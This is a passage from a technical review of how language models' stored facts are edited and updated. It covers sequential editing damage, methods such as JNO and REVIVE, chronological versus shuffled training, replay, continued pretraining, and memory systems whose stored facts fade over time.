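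If real facts behave the same way, replacing one football club with a similar club should do less damage than a bizarre change. Most real updates would then be safer than the invented edits in CounterFact. The ring experiments can't confirm this, because they don't include people, clubs or facts that change over time.

### Repeated edits

Keeping a model up to date takes thousands of edits, and their small effects on other facts can add up. In a linear memory with 4,096 dimensions, two random keys typically overlap by about 0.016, so an edit typically leaks about 1.6 per cent of its change into an unrelated fact. If the edits are equal in size and the leaks point in random directions, 1,000 edits change that fact by about 0.016 × √1000 ≈ 0.5, or half the size of one edit. After about 4,000 edits, the change is as large as a whole edit. If the leaks all pointed the same way, the change would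 reach 16 times the size of one edit after 1,000 edits.

AlphaEdit's protection is only approximate, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites work that measured how its leaks build up as edits accumulate.

The damage can extend to abilities unrelated to the edited facts. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method after 1,000 sequential edits, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. Three combinations fell to about that level: AlphaEdit on a Qwen model scored 27.5 per cent, MEMIT on a Mistral model 24.3 per cent, and an aggressively trained LoRA adapter on Mistral 21.3 per cent. MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.5 per cent. No method was safe or unsafe in general. The MEMIT scores may be too low because the experiment estimated the covariance of the keys from a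 smaller sample than usual.

In all these runs, the models still gave the new answers to the edited questions, and their scores on neighbouring facts looked normal. A developer who checked only efficacy and specificity could therefore release a model that had lost most of its general knowledge.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link the collapse to a few directions in each weight matrix. A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. The directions it stretches most are called the dominant singular directions, and they found that general abilities depend heavily on these. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, and the disruption closely tracked the loss of both general ability and editing success. This damage differs from a leak between two similar keys because it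 affects every input that uses those directions.

*RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes a further problem, which occurs when the same fact is updated repeatedly. In its example, a model was edited to store who the world's richest person was at several different times. Each new edit overwrote earlier ones, and the model ended up with one dominant answer for every date. "The richest person in 2021" is a lasting fact because it names a year, so here a time-sensitive update did destroy lasting facts. However, the lost facts were earlier answers to the same question, not separate facts such as a birthplace.

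### Protecting neighbouring facts

Methods that limit the damage can act on the model's output or its weights. *KLOD* (2026) tries to preserve the model's probabilities for all the other words while fine-tuning it on a new answer. It argues that small shifts in those probabilities may accumulate over many edits and eventually show up as damage to other facts. REVIVE, a method from Zhang and colleagues, protects the dominant singular directions of the weights during each edit. It substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

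Training on richer text can also help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces new facts through stories and trains the model to reason with them. When Qwen3 was trained on five successive batches of MQuAKE edits, its accuracy on earlier batches fell only modestly, and the method did not lower MMLU scores.

None of these methods specifies which related facts should change. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out the consequences of an edit, which the developer can then also write into the model. For Ronaldo's transfer, a rule connecting a player's club with its league would add an edit changing his league from La Liga to Serie A.

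Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), the method that Huang and colleagues propose, combines such a list of consequences with a list of facts to preserve. For the transfer, the first list would contain Ronaldo's club, city and league, and the second his birthplace. Like ROME, JNO looks for a value vᵢ to store under each key kᵢ, but it chooses the values for the whole first list together, by minimizing

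Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term rewards values that make the model give the new answers oᵢ. The second penalizes large changes, and the penalty grows with dᵢ, the largest cosine between the edited fact's key and the key of any fact on the list to preserve. The third keeps the values of two edited facts close together when their keys are similar, which is when sᵢⱼ is large. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalties. A version of AlphaEdit then writes the values into the weights.

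Huang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an edited fact can change if the facts to preserve must not change at all:

‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖ ≤ B‖kᵢ‖√(1 − dᵢ²)

where B limits the size of the weight update. If dᵢ is 0.6, the largest possible change is 80 per cent of what it would be for orthogonal keys. If two facts have the same key, dᵢ is 1 and the limit is 0. This is the case for Ronaldo's club and birthplace when his name comes first, so JNO can only keep the change small and rely on later layers to separate the two questions.

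JNO checks whether the planned values produce the right answers before it writes an edit, and rejects the edit if they don't. In a test on 839 RippleEdits changes to facts about popular subjects, made in batches of ten, it rejected 3.7 per cent of the edits. All the methods in the test received the same lists of related facts.

| Method, on Llama 3 8B | Edited fact (%) | Logical consequences (%) | Subject under another name (%) | Other facts about the subject (%) |
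|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9 | 62.7 | 67.1 | 55.6 |
| JNO without refusals | 98.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

JNO did less damage to other facts and handled the consequences of edits better, but scored about three points lower on the edited facts themselves. The scores include refused edits, so JNO didn't gain by leaving out hard cases. Refusing fewer than 4 per cent of the edits raised the other scores by about six points, perhaps because a few bad edits had damaged facts well beyond their own subjects. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty on large changes, preservation of other facts about the subject fell from 72.4 to 56.1 per cent, close to AlphaEdit's score.

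Even with JNO, more than a quarter of the answers in the last column were wrong. The method also depends on accurate lists. In an audit of 200 edits from each of three datasets, 87 to 92.5 per cent of the lists were free of errors and contradictions. JNO doesn't use permanence labels, but one could help compile the list of facts to preserve, since a birthplace always belongs on that list after a transfer.

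### Damage to timeless facts from time-sensitive edits

A search found no studies that specifically measure how time-sensitive edits affect timeless facts. Work on temporal editing, such as *PRISM Edit*, mostly tests whether a model still gives the old answers for past dates. CRAFT comes closer with its separate score for common-sense locality, but common-sense facts aren't the same as lasting facts about the edited subject, such as the birthplace of a player who has just changed teams.

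RippleEdits contains most of what such a study would need: edits to people's changeable facts, questions about lasting ones such as a person's mother, and a relation for every fact. However, Cohen and colleagues report one score for all relations together. They also selected their "recent" edits by when someone modified the Wikidata entry, so those edits mix lasting and changing facts. A birthplace added in late 2022 would count as recent, just like a transfer.

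It is still reasonable to infer that time-sensitive edits damage timeless facts about the same subject. Tests of other facts about an edited subject include lasting ones, and many of the tested facts became wrong in every model and with every method. No editing formula treats lasting facts differently. The inference is weaker for facts about other subjects. CLaRE's correlations suggest that the risk depends on how similar two facts' activations are, and lasting facts such as Hepburn's birthplace have activations similar to those of many other facts. The ring experiments show that damage can spread between unrelated sets of facts, but they tested this only in an artificial world where nothing changes over time.

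These results don't show whether an edit disrupts lasting facts more or less than changing ones. It might disrupt lasting facts less, because models in the MuLan experiments were on average more confident about them, and the same disturbance would overturn fewer confident answers. To test this, researchers could split the RippleEdits questions by whether the answer can change, then compare lasting and changing facts whose activations were equally similar to those of the edited fact and whose answers were equally confident before the edit.

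## Training experiments that add facts in sequence or in time order

Editing methods such as ROME change a few matrices that a researcher has chosen in advance. Developers more often update a model by training it further on new text, which can change every weight. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge while it learns something new. Training experiments are a good way to study this because researchers decide which facts a model learns, in what order and in what words.

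### Keeping, updating and adding

In 2022, Jang and colleagues named this problem continual knowledge learning. Their three goals were to retain facts that don't depend on time, update outdated facts, and acquire new ones, as Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) recount in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. Each goal needs its own score, because a model that learned 100 new facts and lost 100 lasting ones could have the same average score as before.

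Early work treated forgetting as the normal result of training on new text alone. In 2021, Dhingra and colleagues attributed it partly to missing dates, since a standard model has no information about which text is old and which is new. When they trained T5 with the year in front of each text, they could update the model later without losing what it had learned from older text. The updated model performed about as well as one retrained from scratch, after one-thirtieth of the training steps. Later experiments have used larger models and much more text.

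### Twenty invented facts, one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the simplest kind of sequence by writing 20 facts into Qwen3 4B one at a time. The facts were invented, and most contradicted ordinary knowledge. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the researchers trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights, then trained the next adapter on the merged model. At the end, they asked the model new questions about the first 19 facts.

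One experiment compared training on repeated statements, which gave a fact in two fixed formats, with training on varied examples, which gave the same fact in 24 forms. These forms included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with the rule that the fact breaks.

Some test questions asked for the fact itself. Others required the model to apply it, for instance to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict scoring, the model had to reach the right conclusion, that the cold would melt the vessel. Lenient scoring also accepted an answer that stated the fact without applying it.

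Right after a single write, models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring, so they could often recite a fact they couldn't use. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. After all 20 writes, strict accuracy on the earlier facts was 1 per cent with repeated statements and 46 per cent with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

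O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, distillation left between 13 and 31 per cent. It worked best when the model learned from answers it had written itself, but direct training on varied examples still worked better.

### How later facts affect earlier ones

In the main comparison, every fact in a sequence had the same kind of training data, so varied examples might have helped either by storing each fact more firmly or by making each new fact interfere less with the others. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact and then ten more, choosing the training data for the first fact independently of the data for the later ones. They repeated this for 24 first facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after the ten later writes.

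| Training data for the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements (%) | Later facts as varied examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The data for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, while the data for the first fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't protect a fact just by teaching it well, because whether the model retains it depends mostly on how the developer teaches later facts.

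The wrong answers suggest a reason. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements answered every question about a fact wrongly at the end of a run. About 69 per cent of those answers gave the newest fact instead. A model can do well in this kind of training by producing the same sentence whatever the question is, so each new fact may replace the last one as the standard reply. This shortcut is less useful with varied examples, which reward different answers to different questions.

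The size of the updates may also explain some of the forgetting. Training for 24 steps on one sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger updates tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not match the update sizes. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic tests also fell, so part of the forgetting may be due to general damage to the model.

The failed facts had not disappeared completely. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. Writing a fact into the model raised this number, and in the 54 failed cases a median of 69 per cent of that gain remained. A sentence that had risen from −40 to −10, for example, would still be at about −19. This is indirect evidence that the facts had become hard to reach rather than been erased. However, they measured only one sentence per fact and didn't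 show that the lost answers could be recovered.

### Keeping the updates apart

If the linear-memory account of interference is right, updates in separate directions should do less damage. O'Neill and colleagues tested a version of this idea with O-LoRA, a method that penalizes each new adapter for reading from the same input directions as earlier adapters. The penalty reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). Strict accuracy on questions that required the model to use earlier facts was 46.7 per cent with the penalty and 44.4 per cent without it. With only three runs of each, the difference is too small to show an improvement.

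This result is evidence against the simplest account of interference, but the penalty had little overlap to remove. Each adapter reads from 16 directions, and vectors in Qwen3 4B have 2,560 dimensions. Two random sets of 16 directions would overlap by about 16/2560, or 0.006, and the adapters trained without the penalty overlapped only slightly more than that.

The penalty also compares adapters with each other, but the linear formula depends on the overlap between an update and the keys of earlier facts. If all questions produce similar activations at the point where the answer begins, one update can affect the answers to all of them, even when the adapters are orthogonal. That would also fit the tendency to answer with the newest fact.

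### Biographies in chronological order

The facts about Zorvathine and its companions never changed. To study changing facts, Zhao and Zhu trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies, the same biographies they used to calculate how much a model gains from knowing the year. Their smallest model learned about 25,000 invented people, each with 1,000 records between 2000 and 2024. A person's birthday and birth city never changed. Their university and field of study typically changed three times, and their employer and the employer's city ten times.

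The models had 110, 350 or 682 million parameters. Half of the models received each person's records in chronological order, and the other half received the same records shuffled. Versions also differed in whether the year appeared on all, half or none of the records.

Chronological training produced what Zhao and Zhu call specialists. In every pass through the data, accuracy for a given year rose when training reached that year and fell again as training moved on. Shuffled training produced generalists, which did well on all years.

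Specialists were quicker to update. To correct the employer of a man named John Ivy Bi from Google to PepsiCo, for example, Zhao and Zhu trained a LoRA adapter until PepsiCo became more probable than Google, and counted the steps. The table gives the median number of steps for such replacements.

| Parameters | Year on the records | Chronological (steps) | Shuffled (steps) | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
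| 110 million | None | 51 | 88 | 42 |
| 110 million | All | 53 | 73 | 27 |
| 350 million | None | 50 | 116 | 57 |
| 350 million | All | 55 | 90 | 39 |
| 682 million | None | 49 | 118 | 58 |
| 682 million | All | 54 | 87.5 | 38 |

Adding facts about people the model had never seen was also faster. Savings across all comparisons ranged from 27 to 58 per cent. The pattern held under stricter definitions of success and with other optimizers.

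In all nine models trained in chronological order, replacing a fast-changing fact, such as an employer, took 12 to 29 per cent fewer steps than replacing a slow-changing one, such as a university. In the nine models trained in shuffled order, the difference was never more than 7 per cent in either direction. Other differences between employers and universities can't explain this contrast, because they were the same in both groups of models. How often a fact had changed affected how easily it could change again, but only in models trained on the changes in order.

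The chronological models also learned employers faster than universities for people they hadn't seen before. The effect therefore seems to depend on the kind of attribute, not on what the model remembers about a particular person. Similarly, MuLan's probes mostly detected information about the relation. However, Zhao and Zhu's breakdown leaves out birthdays and birth cities, so it doesn't show how hard it was to rewrite a fact that had never changed.

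### A law for the cost of an update

Zhao and Zhu derived a formula that predicts the number of steps from two measurements made before the update begins. One is the gap between the old answer and the new one:

D = ln P_old − ln P_new

If the model gives Google a probability of 0.98 and PepsiCo 0.0001, D is about 9.2. The update succeeds when D reaches 0.

The other measurement is the gradient g, which lists how strongly each adapter weight affects the log-probability of the new answer. Zhao and Zhu used Adam, a standard optimizer. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same small amount, the learning rate η, in whichever direction helps. A weight with slope gᵢ therefore contributes about η|gᵢ|, and the whole step closes the gap by about η‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. Later steps are somewhat faster on average, which a constant A takes into account.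 Dividing the gap by the average speed gives the number of steps:

N ≈ D / (ηA‖g‖₁)

With η = 0.00001, A = 1.27 and an invented gradient sum of 14,500, each step closes about 0.18 of the gap, and the update takes 50 steps. Halving the gradient sum would double the number of steps to 100.

Zhao and Zhu fitted A once, using some of the chronological models. The resulting predictions correlated at 0.91 with the observed steps across all model sizes and orderings. The gap D was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller in chronological models, but their gradients were consistently larger, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8 for replacements. These larger gradients account for most of the chronological models' advantage. The difference came mainly from the middle layers.

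Using the same value of A for both models overstates the advantage of chronological training. In the smallest undated models, chronological training made the gap 1.27 times as large as shuffled training did, and the gradient 2.82 times as large. The law therefore predicts that the chronological model needs 45 per cent as many steps as the shuffled model, but the observed figure was 58 per cent. The shuffled model sped up more during the update, averaging 1.8 times its initial speed, compared with 1.3 times for the chronological model. Allowing for this difference raises the prediction to about 62 per cent.

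The law also doesn't derive the size of the gradient from the order of training. One possible explanation is that a chronological model, which replaces each person's employer about ten times in every pass through the data, ends up with weights that make such replacements easy.

### Shuffling the past and ordering the present

A specialist that has lost most past years would be of little use for looking up facts, so Zhao and Zhu combined shuffled and chronological order in one training run. They shuffled all records from before 2021 and kept their dates. They put each person's records from 2021 onwards in chronological order and removed the dates from half of them. The model answered questions well about both past years and the present. Compared with a model trained on the same records fully shuffled, it needed 16 to 44 per cent fewer steps for an update and forgot 5 to 57 per cent fewer facts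 about other people.

The order of training also affected the results of the standard editing methods. Zhao and Zhu made 60 edits to facts that change over time in the 110-million-parameter models, then counted how many other answers had changed.

| Method | Other people's facts, mixed order (%) | Other people's facts, shuffled (%) | Same person's past answers, mixed order (%) | Same person's past answers, shuffled (%) |
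|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 2.1 | 4.2 | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.9 | 2.2 | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.2 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 24.7 |

Damage to other people's facts fell by half or more. But ROME destroyed about four-fifths of the edited person's dated history under either order, much as it had destroyed the old answers in Yin and colleagues' tests on GPT-J. The crowding problem also affected AlphaEdit in these small models. With its usual threshold, one layer had no unused directions, so Zhao and Zhu had to relax the threshold before the method could edit that layer.

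Zhao and Zhu also found these benefits in a similar dataset they built about software tools whose settings change from one version to the next. When a question left out the version number, a model trained on the mixed order gave the latest setting 98 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the model trained on shuffled records. The shuffled records left the same ambiguity as the undated sentences about Anna's two employers.

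### Web pages in chronological order

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, compared training in time order with training in shuffled order on real web text. They trained models with six billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web snapshots. They gave one model snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in order and saved a copy of it after each year of data. They gave the other shuffled snapshots from 2020 to 2024.

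KairosQA, built from Wikidata to test the models, contains 7,167 pairs of a subject and a relation, such as the Charlotte Hornets and "head coach", and each question names a year. Every pair's answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. The selection favours popular subjects, to make it less likely that a model answers wrongly because its training text never covered the subject. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options come mainly from neighbouring years, so a model that associates James Borrego with the Hornets but doesn't know when he coached them will often fail.

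Each copy of the chronological model did best on the year just before its training text ended. The shuffled model peaked at 2015 and 2020 and did little better than guessing on 2024, although its text ran to that year. Fabre and colleagues suggest that old facts recur in many snapshots, so they appear more often than recent ones in the shuffled model's training text. Six open models from other developers also did worse on recent years.

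The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the chronological model's last year of text was from 2025, when web pages would still have discussed 2024. But the earlier copies had no extra year of text beyond their own endpoints, and they showed the same recent peak.

The differences were modest. The final chronological model chose the correct answer to 34 per cent of questions about 2018, 32 per cent about 2020 and 39 per cent about 2024. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. The model's recall of older answers had therefore weakened, but it had not forgotten them altogether. It did as well as the shuffled model on general tests of language and knowledge.

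Fabre and colleagues tried two ways of recovering the older answers. They averaged the weights of the yearly copies in several proportions, but every average they reported did worse than the final model in every year tested. They also ended training with half 2025 text and half selected 2020 text. This slightly improved multiple-choice answers about older years but lowered scores for 2021 to 2025.

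### Replay in a larger model

Replay means mixing old material into new training. Zhao and Zhu got much better results when the replay covered the same facts they tested. They continued training Google's Gemma 2 9B for 140 million tokens on a mix of ordinary web text and questions about 5,324 changing facts from KairosQA. Some questions asked for recent answers without naming a year, and others covered the whole history with years. In one version they presented the recent answers in chronological order, and in the other they shuffled everything.

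With chronological order, accuracy rose from 42 to 98 per cent on current answers and from 40 to 99 per cent on past years. Later updates took 1.3 times fewer steps than in the original model and 1.8 times fewer than in the shuffled version.

For KairosQA facts missing from the replay, the model lost about 25 per cent of the past-year answers it had originally got right. The loss was about the same in the chronological and shuffled versions, so the order of training can't have caused it. Accuracy on CounterFact, whose questions mostly concern facts that don't change, stayed at 89 per cent. The damage was therefore concentrated on questions that closely resembled the training material but had different answers.

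### Continued pretraining on recent web text

Öncel and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They continued pretraining six open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. The main runs used six billion tokens. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle, a benchmark of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news.

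The main measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't score well by always answering "true". On questions about events after the cutoff, it rose for five of the six models, by 0.043 on average over all six. On questions about events before the cutoff, where forgetting would show up, it also rose for five of six, by 0.027 on average. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original models' scores.

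These averages hide many changes in both directions. The table shows the percentage of all pre-cutoff questions on which each model's answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

| Model | True or false: gained (%) | True or false: lost (%) | Multiple choice: gained (%) | Multiple choice: lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
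| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

By this simpler count, only four of the six models improved on true-or-false questions and four on multiple choice. Across 191 combinations of model, question type and training settings, models that gained more answers also tended to lose more, with about 0.6 more lost for each additional answer gained. At the highest learning rates tested, losses matched gains in some models and exceeded them in others.

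Some changes in the table don't reflect a change in knowledge. If a model guesses at random on a true-or-false question before and after training, it will go from right to wrong a quarter of the time without having forgotten anything. OLMo 2 7B gained almost 17 points net on true-or-false questions about old events but only 2 on multiple choice. This may be because it became better at judging true-or-false statements in general, not because it recalled many more old events.

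### Why some experiments find more forgetting

The studies disagree partly because their tests measure different things. O'Neill and colleagues asked open questions and followed individual facts, while Öncel and colleagues' main result is a net score on questions with a fixed set of answers. A model can fail every open question about a fact even though the correct answer keeps much of its likelihood, as happened in the Qwen3 experiment. Such a model might still pick the right answer from a list. Öncel and colleagues' models also lost many individual answers, but they usually gained more than they lost.

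The training text also differed in variety. Six billion tokens of web pages rarely push a model towards any one sentence, while 24 steps on a single statement push it almost entirely towards that statement. The gap between 1 and 46 per cent suggests that variety can matter a lot, although the larger weight changes may account for part of it.

Overlap with older text is probably the largest difference. The later invented facts didn't repeat any of the earlier ones, and a former employer in the chronological biographies didn't return until the next pass through the data. In the web snapshots that Öncel and colleagues used, 60 to 70 per cent of page addresses had appeared in earlier snapshots, so new training text repeated much of the old. They give this as the main reason for the improvement on older questions, but they didn't run a comparison without the overlap. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting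 Problem* (2026) offers some support, finding that training on older text and testing on newer text lowers a model's performance more than the reverse, as we would expect if new pages still contain much about the past. The Gemma test supports the same explanation within a single model, since past answers improved where the replay covered them and got worse where it didn't.

Overlap shouldn't protect all facts equally, though. When a crawler returns to a page about Ronaldo after a transfer, his birthplace is still listed as Funchal, but his current club is different. Ordinary web text would then keep repeating lasting facts, while outdated answers about changing facts would appear less often. This would explain how Fabre and colleagues' chronological model could do worse on former coaches and clubs while matching the shuffled model on general knowledge.

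No study seems to have followed lasting and changing facts about the same people through training that adds facts in sequence or in time order. KairosQA excludes lasting relations by design. Zhao and Zhu use biographies that contain both kinds of fact, but they report accuracy for past years only on the attributes that change, and they don't report forgetting separately for birthdays and employers.

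## Systems that give stored facts a date, a lifespan or a separate place

Ordinary training doesn't label facts by how long they are likely to stay true, but researchers can try to supply that label. They can put a date on the training text, make each stored fact fade at its own rate, reserve separate weights for new facts, or keep changing facts outside the model. If changing facts are hard to update because the label is missing, these systems should handle them better without losing lasting facts.

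### Training with the year in front

The simplest version of this idea is the copy of T5 that Dhingra and colleagues trained with the year in front of each text, as in "year: 2014". They hid a name or date in each sentence, and the model had to fill it in. Without the year, a model learns P(y | x), the probability of the missing words y given the rest of the sentence x. With the year t, it learns

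P(y | x, t)

With the year, Anna's two employers no longer compete for the same probability.

Adding the year raised TempLAMA scores only slightly for the period the training articles covered. On questions about 2019 and 2020, which came after those articles, the score rose from 19.8 to 22.2. This gain came from keeping answers that were still right, since none of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. Larger models benefited more. The year made no real difference to a model with 110 million parameters, but it raised the score of one with 11 billion from 28.4 to 30.5.

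The model's confidence is more relevant to whether it separates lasting facts from changing ones. Dhingra and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and asked them again for later years, up to 2029. The model trained on text labelled with its year lost confidence faster in answers that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than in answers that had stayed the same. However, the two groups may have contained different mixes of relations, so the model could have learned which kinds of fact change rather than which individual facts do.

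They also wrote 86 questions about the future, each with a city or country as the answer. The model was more uncertain about where the NBA All-Star Game, which moves every year, would take place than about where the Space Needle would be. For facts that rarely or never change, its uncertainty stayed roughly level until 2022 and then began to rise, even though those facts had not become more likely to change. Training with dates therefore gave the model something like an expected lifespan for facts, but it was reliable for only a few years ahead. The questions also differed in how many answers were plausible, which affects uncertainty too.

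Later systems use dates in other ways. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate experts on text from different periods, then answers a question that comes with a date using only the experts trained on text from that date or earlier. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) lists other methods, such as feeding the date into the attention calculation or training a model to predict when a document was written.

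### Publication dates and validity periods

All of these methods need dated text. Dhingra and colleagues used news because a news article often has its publication date in its web address or the page's code. Many other web pages have no such date. A crawler records when it fetched a page, but the page may be years old by then. If a supporter's page about Real Madrid has not changed since 2015, dating it by a 2024 crawl would attach the wrong year to everything on it.

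Even a correct publication date may not match the time when a fact was true, since an article from 2018 can describe a transfer in 2009 or a tournament in 2022. About 3.9 per cent of the sentences in the news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1 per cent mentioned the year of publication. For the other 96 per cent or so, the prefix was at best an approximate date. Dhingra and colleagues found it encouraging that these rough dates still helped.

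A date also marks only one point in the period when a fact is true. An article from 2019 that calls Ronaldo a Juventus player is evidence that he played there in 2019, but not that he would leave in 2021. A model has to generalize from many dated examples to estimate how long a fact will last, or someone has to supply the lifespan.

### Adapter columns that fade

In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built a system that gives each stored fact an explicit lifespan in the weights, designed for an assistant that stores facts about its user. "I work as a teacher" may stay true for years, while "I had a bagel for breakfast" is of no use the next day.

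The system adds a LoRA adapter to a frozen model, Qwen3 1.7B. The adapter consists of two small matrices, A and B, and adds BAx to a layer's output for an input x. Matrix A turns the input into 32 numbers, each of which multiplies one column of B. The 32 columns can therefore serve as separate pieces of memory. Storing and recalling a fact takes five steps:

1. A router assigns the fact to two of the 32 columns, which allows 496 different pairs. Related facts go to the same pair, so a new job lands where the old one was.
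2. A controller, a small network with two million parameters, decides whether to store the fact, how strongly, and for how long. The strength is a number of training steps from 20 to 150. The lifespan setting, τ, is one of five values from 25 to 20,000 days.
3. Gradient descent trains only the two chosen columns, and both columns take the new lifespan setting.
4. As time passes, each column shrinks at its own rate.
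5. When a question arrives, the router switches on only the columns for that question. A second adapter reads them and gives either the stored answer or, if the trace is too weak, "Unknown".

If Δt days pass, column i changes by

B_i ← B_i · exp(−Δt/τ_i)

With τ = 20,000, the columns for the teaching job still have exp(−365/20,000), or 98 per cent, of their strength after a year. With τ = 25, the columns for the bagel have 30 per cent after 30 days and almost nothing after a year. Because τ sets a rate of decay rather than an expiry date, when the system stops recalling a fact also depends on how strongly it first stored that fact. Even at the fastest rate, a column still has 67 per cent of its strength after ten days.

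The controller chooses a lifespan based on the content of the new fact, the user's history and the current state of the columns. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained it to imitate a rule-based expert that had access to the true lifespans. Content alone would not have been enough. They estimate that even the best possible predictor working from a fact's wording could explain only about 36 per cent of the variance in their stability scores, and the one they trained explained 22 per cent. The same sentence about a hobby can describe a lifelong interest for one user and a passing one for another. A label for each type of fact, which is roughly what MuLan's probes detected, would miss this difference.

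### Recalling valid facts and dropping expired ones

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash generated the test data, which are histories of 909 invented users, each covering about two to four years. It also labelled every fact with how long it stayed valid. In the main experiments, placeholders such as "FRUIT_4" replaced real words, so that the model being tested couldn't use what it had already learned about apples, for example. The results therefore cover personal facts with known lifespans, not world knowledge such as who coaches a team or governs a country.

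Vijayvargiya and Lokesh asked some questions about a fact while it was valid and others after it had expired, when the right answer was "Unknown". Their main score, balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to five classes of fact, from long-lived to transient. They calculated it for 15 users whose histories they had kept out of training.

For comparison, they also trained LoRA adapters with standard continual-learning methods, which aim to add knowledge without losing any. One of these, PCGrad, adjusts each update so that it doesn't work against recent ones. PCGrad recalled 82 per cent of valid facts, but it and the other standard methods all scored 0.00 on expired ones. These methods had their own reading adapters, so the output format did not prevent them from answering "Unknown". However, they had no way to make one fact fade while another stayed.

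The other competing methods kept facts as dated text outside the model. For each new fact, a language model chose whether to add it, merge it with an old entry or replace an old entry with it, and estimated how many days the fact would last.

| System | Balanced accuracy (%) | Long-lived facts: recalled while valid (%) | Long-lived facts: "Unknown" after expiry (%) | Transient facts: recalled while valid (%) | Transient facts: "Unknown" after expiry (%) |
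|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | 42 | 70 | 0 | 91 | 0 |
| External text, 1.7B manager | 50 | 39 | 53 | 36 | 74 |
| External text, trained 1.7B manager | 55 | 31 | 83 | 40 | 83 |
| Fading columns | 56 | 34 | 78 | 83 | 35 |
| External text, true lifespans, 122B model | 82 | 86 | 77 | 100 | 75 |

The fading columns beat the comparable retrieval system by six points, but only because the retrieval system's manager had no training for the task. With a trained manager, the retrieval system came within one point, which is inside the margin of error. The system in the last row used labels from the generated histories to identify which facts were still valid. When a 122-billion-parameter model had to make these decisions itself, the score was only 53 per cent. Good information about lifespans therefore mattered more than whether the facts were stored in weights or in text.

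### Lasting facts in shared columns

The system recalled only 34 per cent of long-lived facts while they were valid, compared with 70 per cent for PCGrad. Its method for forgetting outdated facts also removed many that it should have kept.

The main reason is that facts share columns. Each new fact resets the lifespan of the columns it uses, and the new lifespan also applies to older facts stored there. Suppose the teaching job uses columns 4 and 9, both with τ = 20,000, and a later breakfast uses columns 9 and 17 with τ = 25. Column 9, which holds half of the job's storage, now fades at the breakfast's rate and will be almost empty within a year.

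Such collisions are hard to avoid with 32 columns. Two random pairs of columns have a 12 per cent chance of overlapping, so after 20 other facts are stored at random, the chance that at least one shares a column with the job is about 93 per cent. In a sample of 56 questions about long-lived facts, the system had last stored the fact an average of 18.5 days earlier when it succeeded and 537 days earlier when it failed.

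Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tried letting each column keep the longest lifespan it had ever received. Recall of long-lived facts rose by about 13 points, but facts about breakfasts also became nearly permanent, and balanced accuracy fell to 45 per cent. Adding 32 columns just for long-lived facts worked better, though it doubled the adapter's size to 22 megabytes per user. Recall of these facts rose from 34 to 75 per cent, but once they had expired, the system correctly answered "Unknown" for only 27 per cent of them, down from 78. When the researchers assigned related facts to columns by a fixed rule instead of a learned router, recall rose from 33 to 70 per cent, and correct "Unknown" answers fell only from 81 to 67 per cent.

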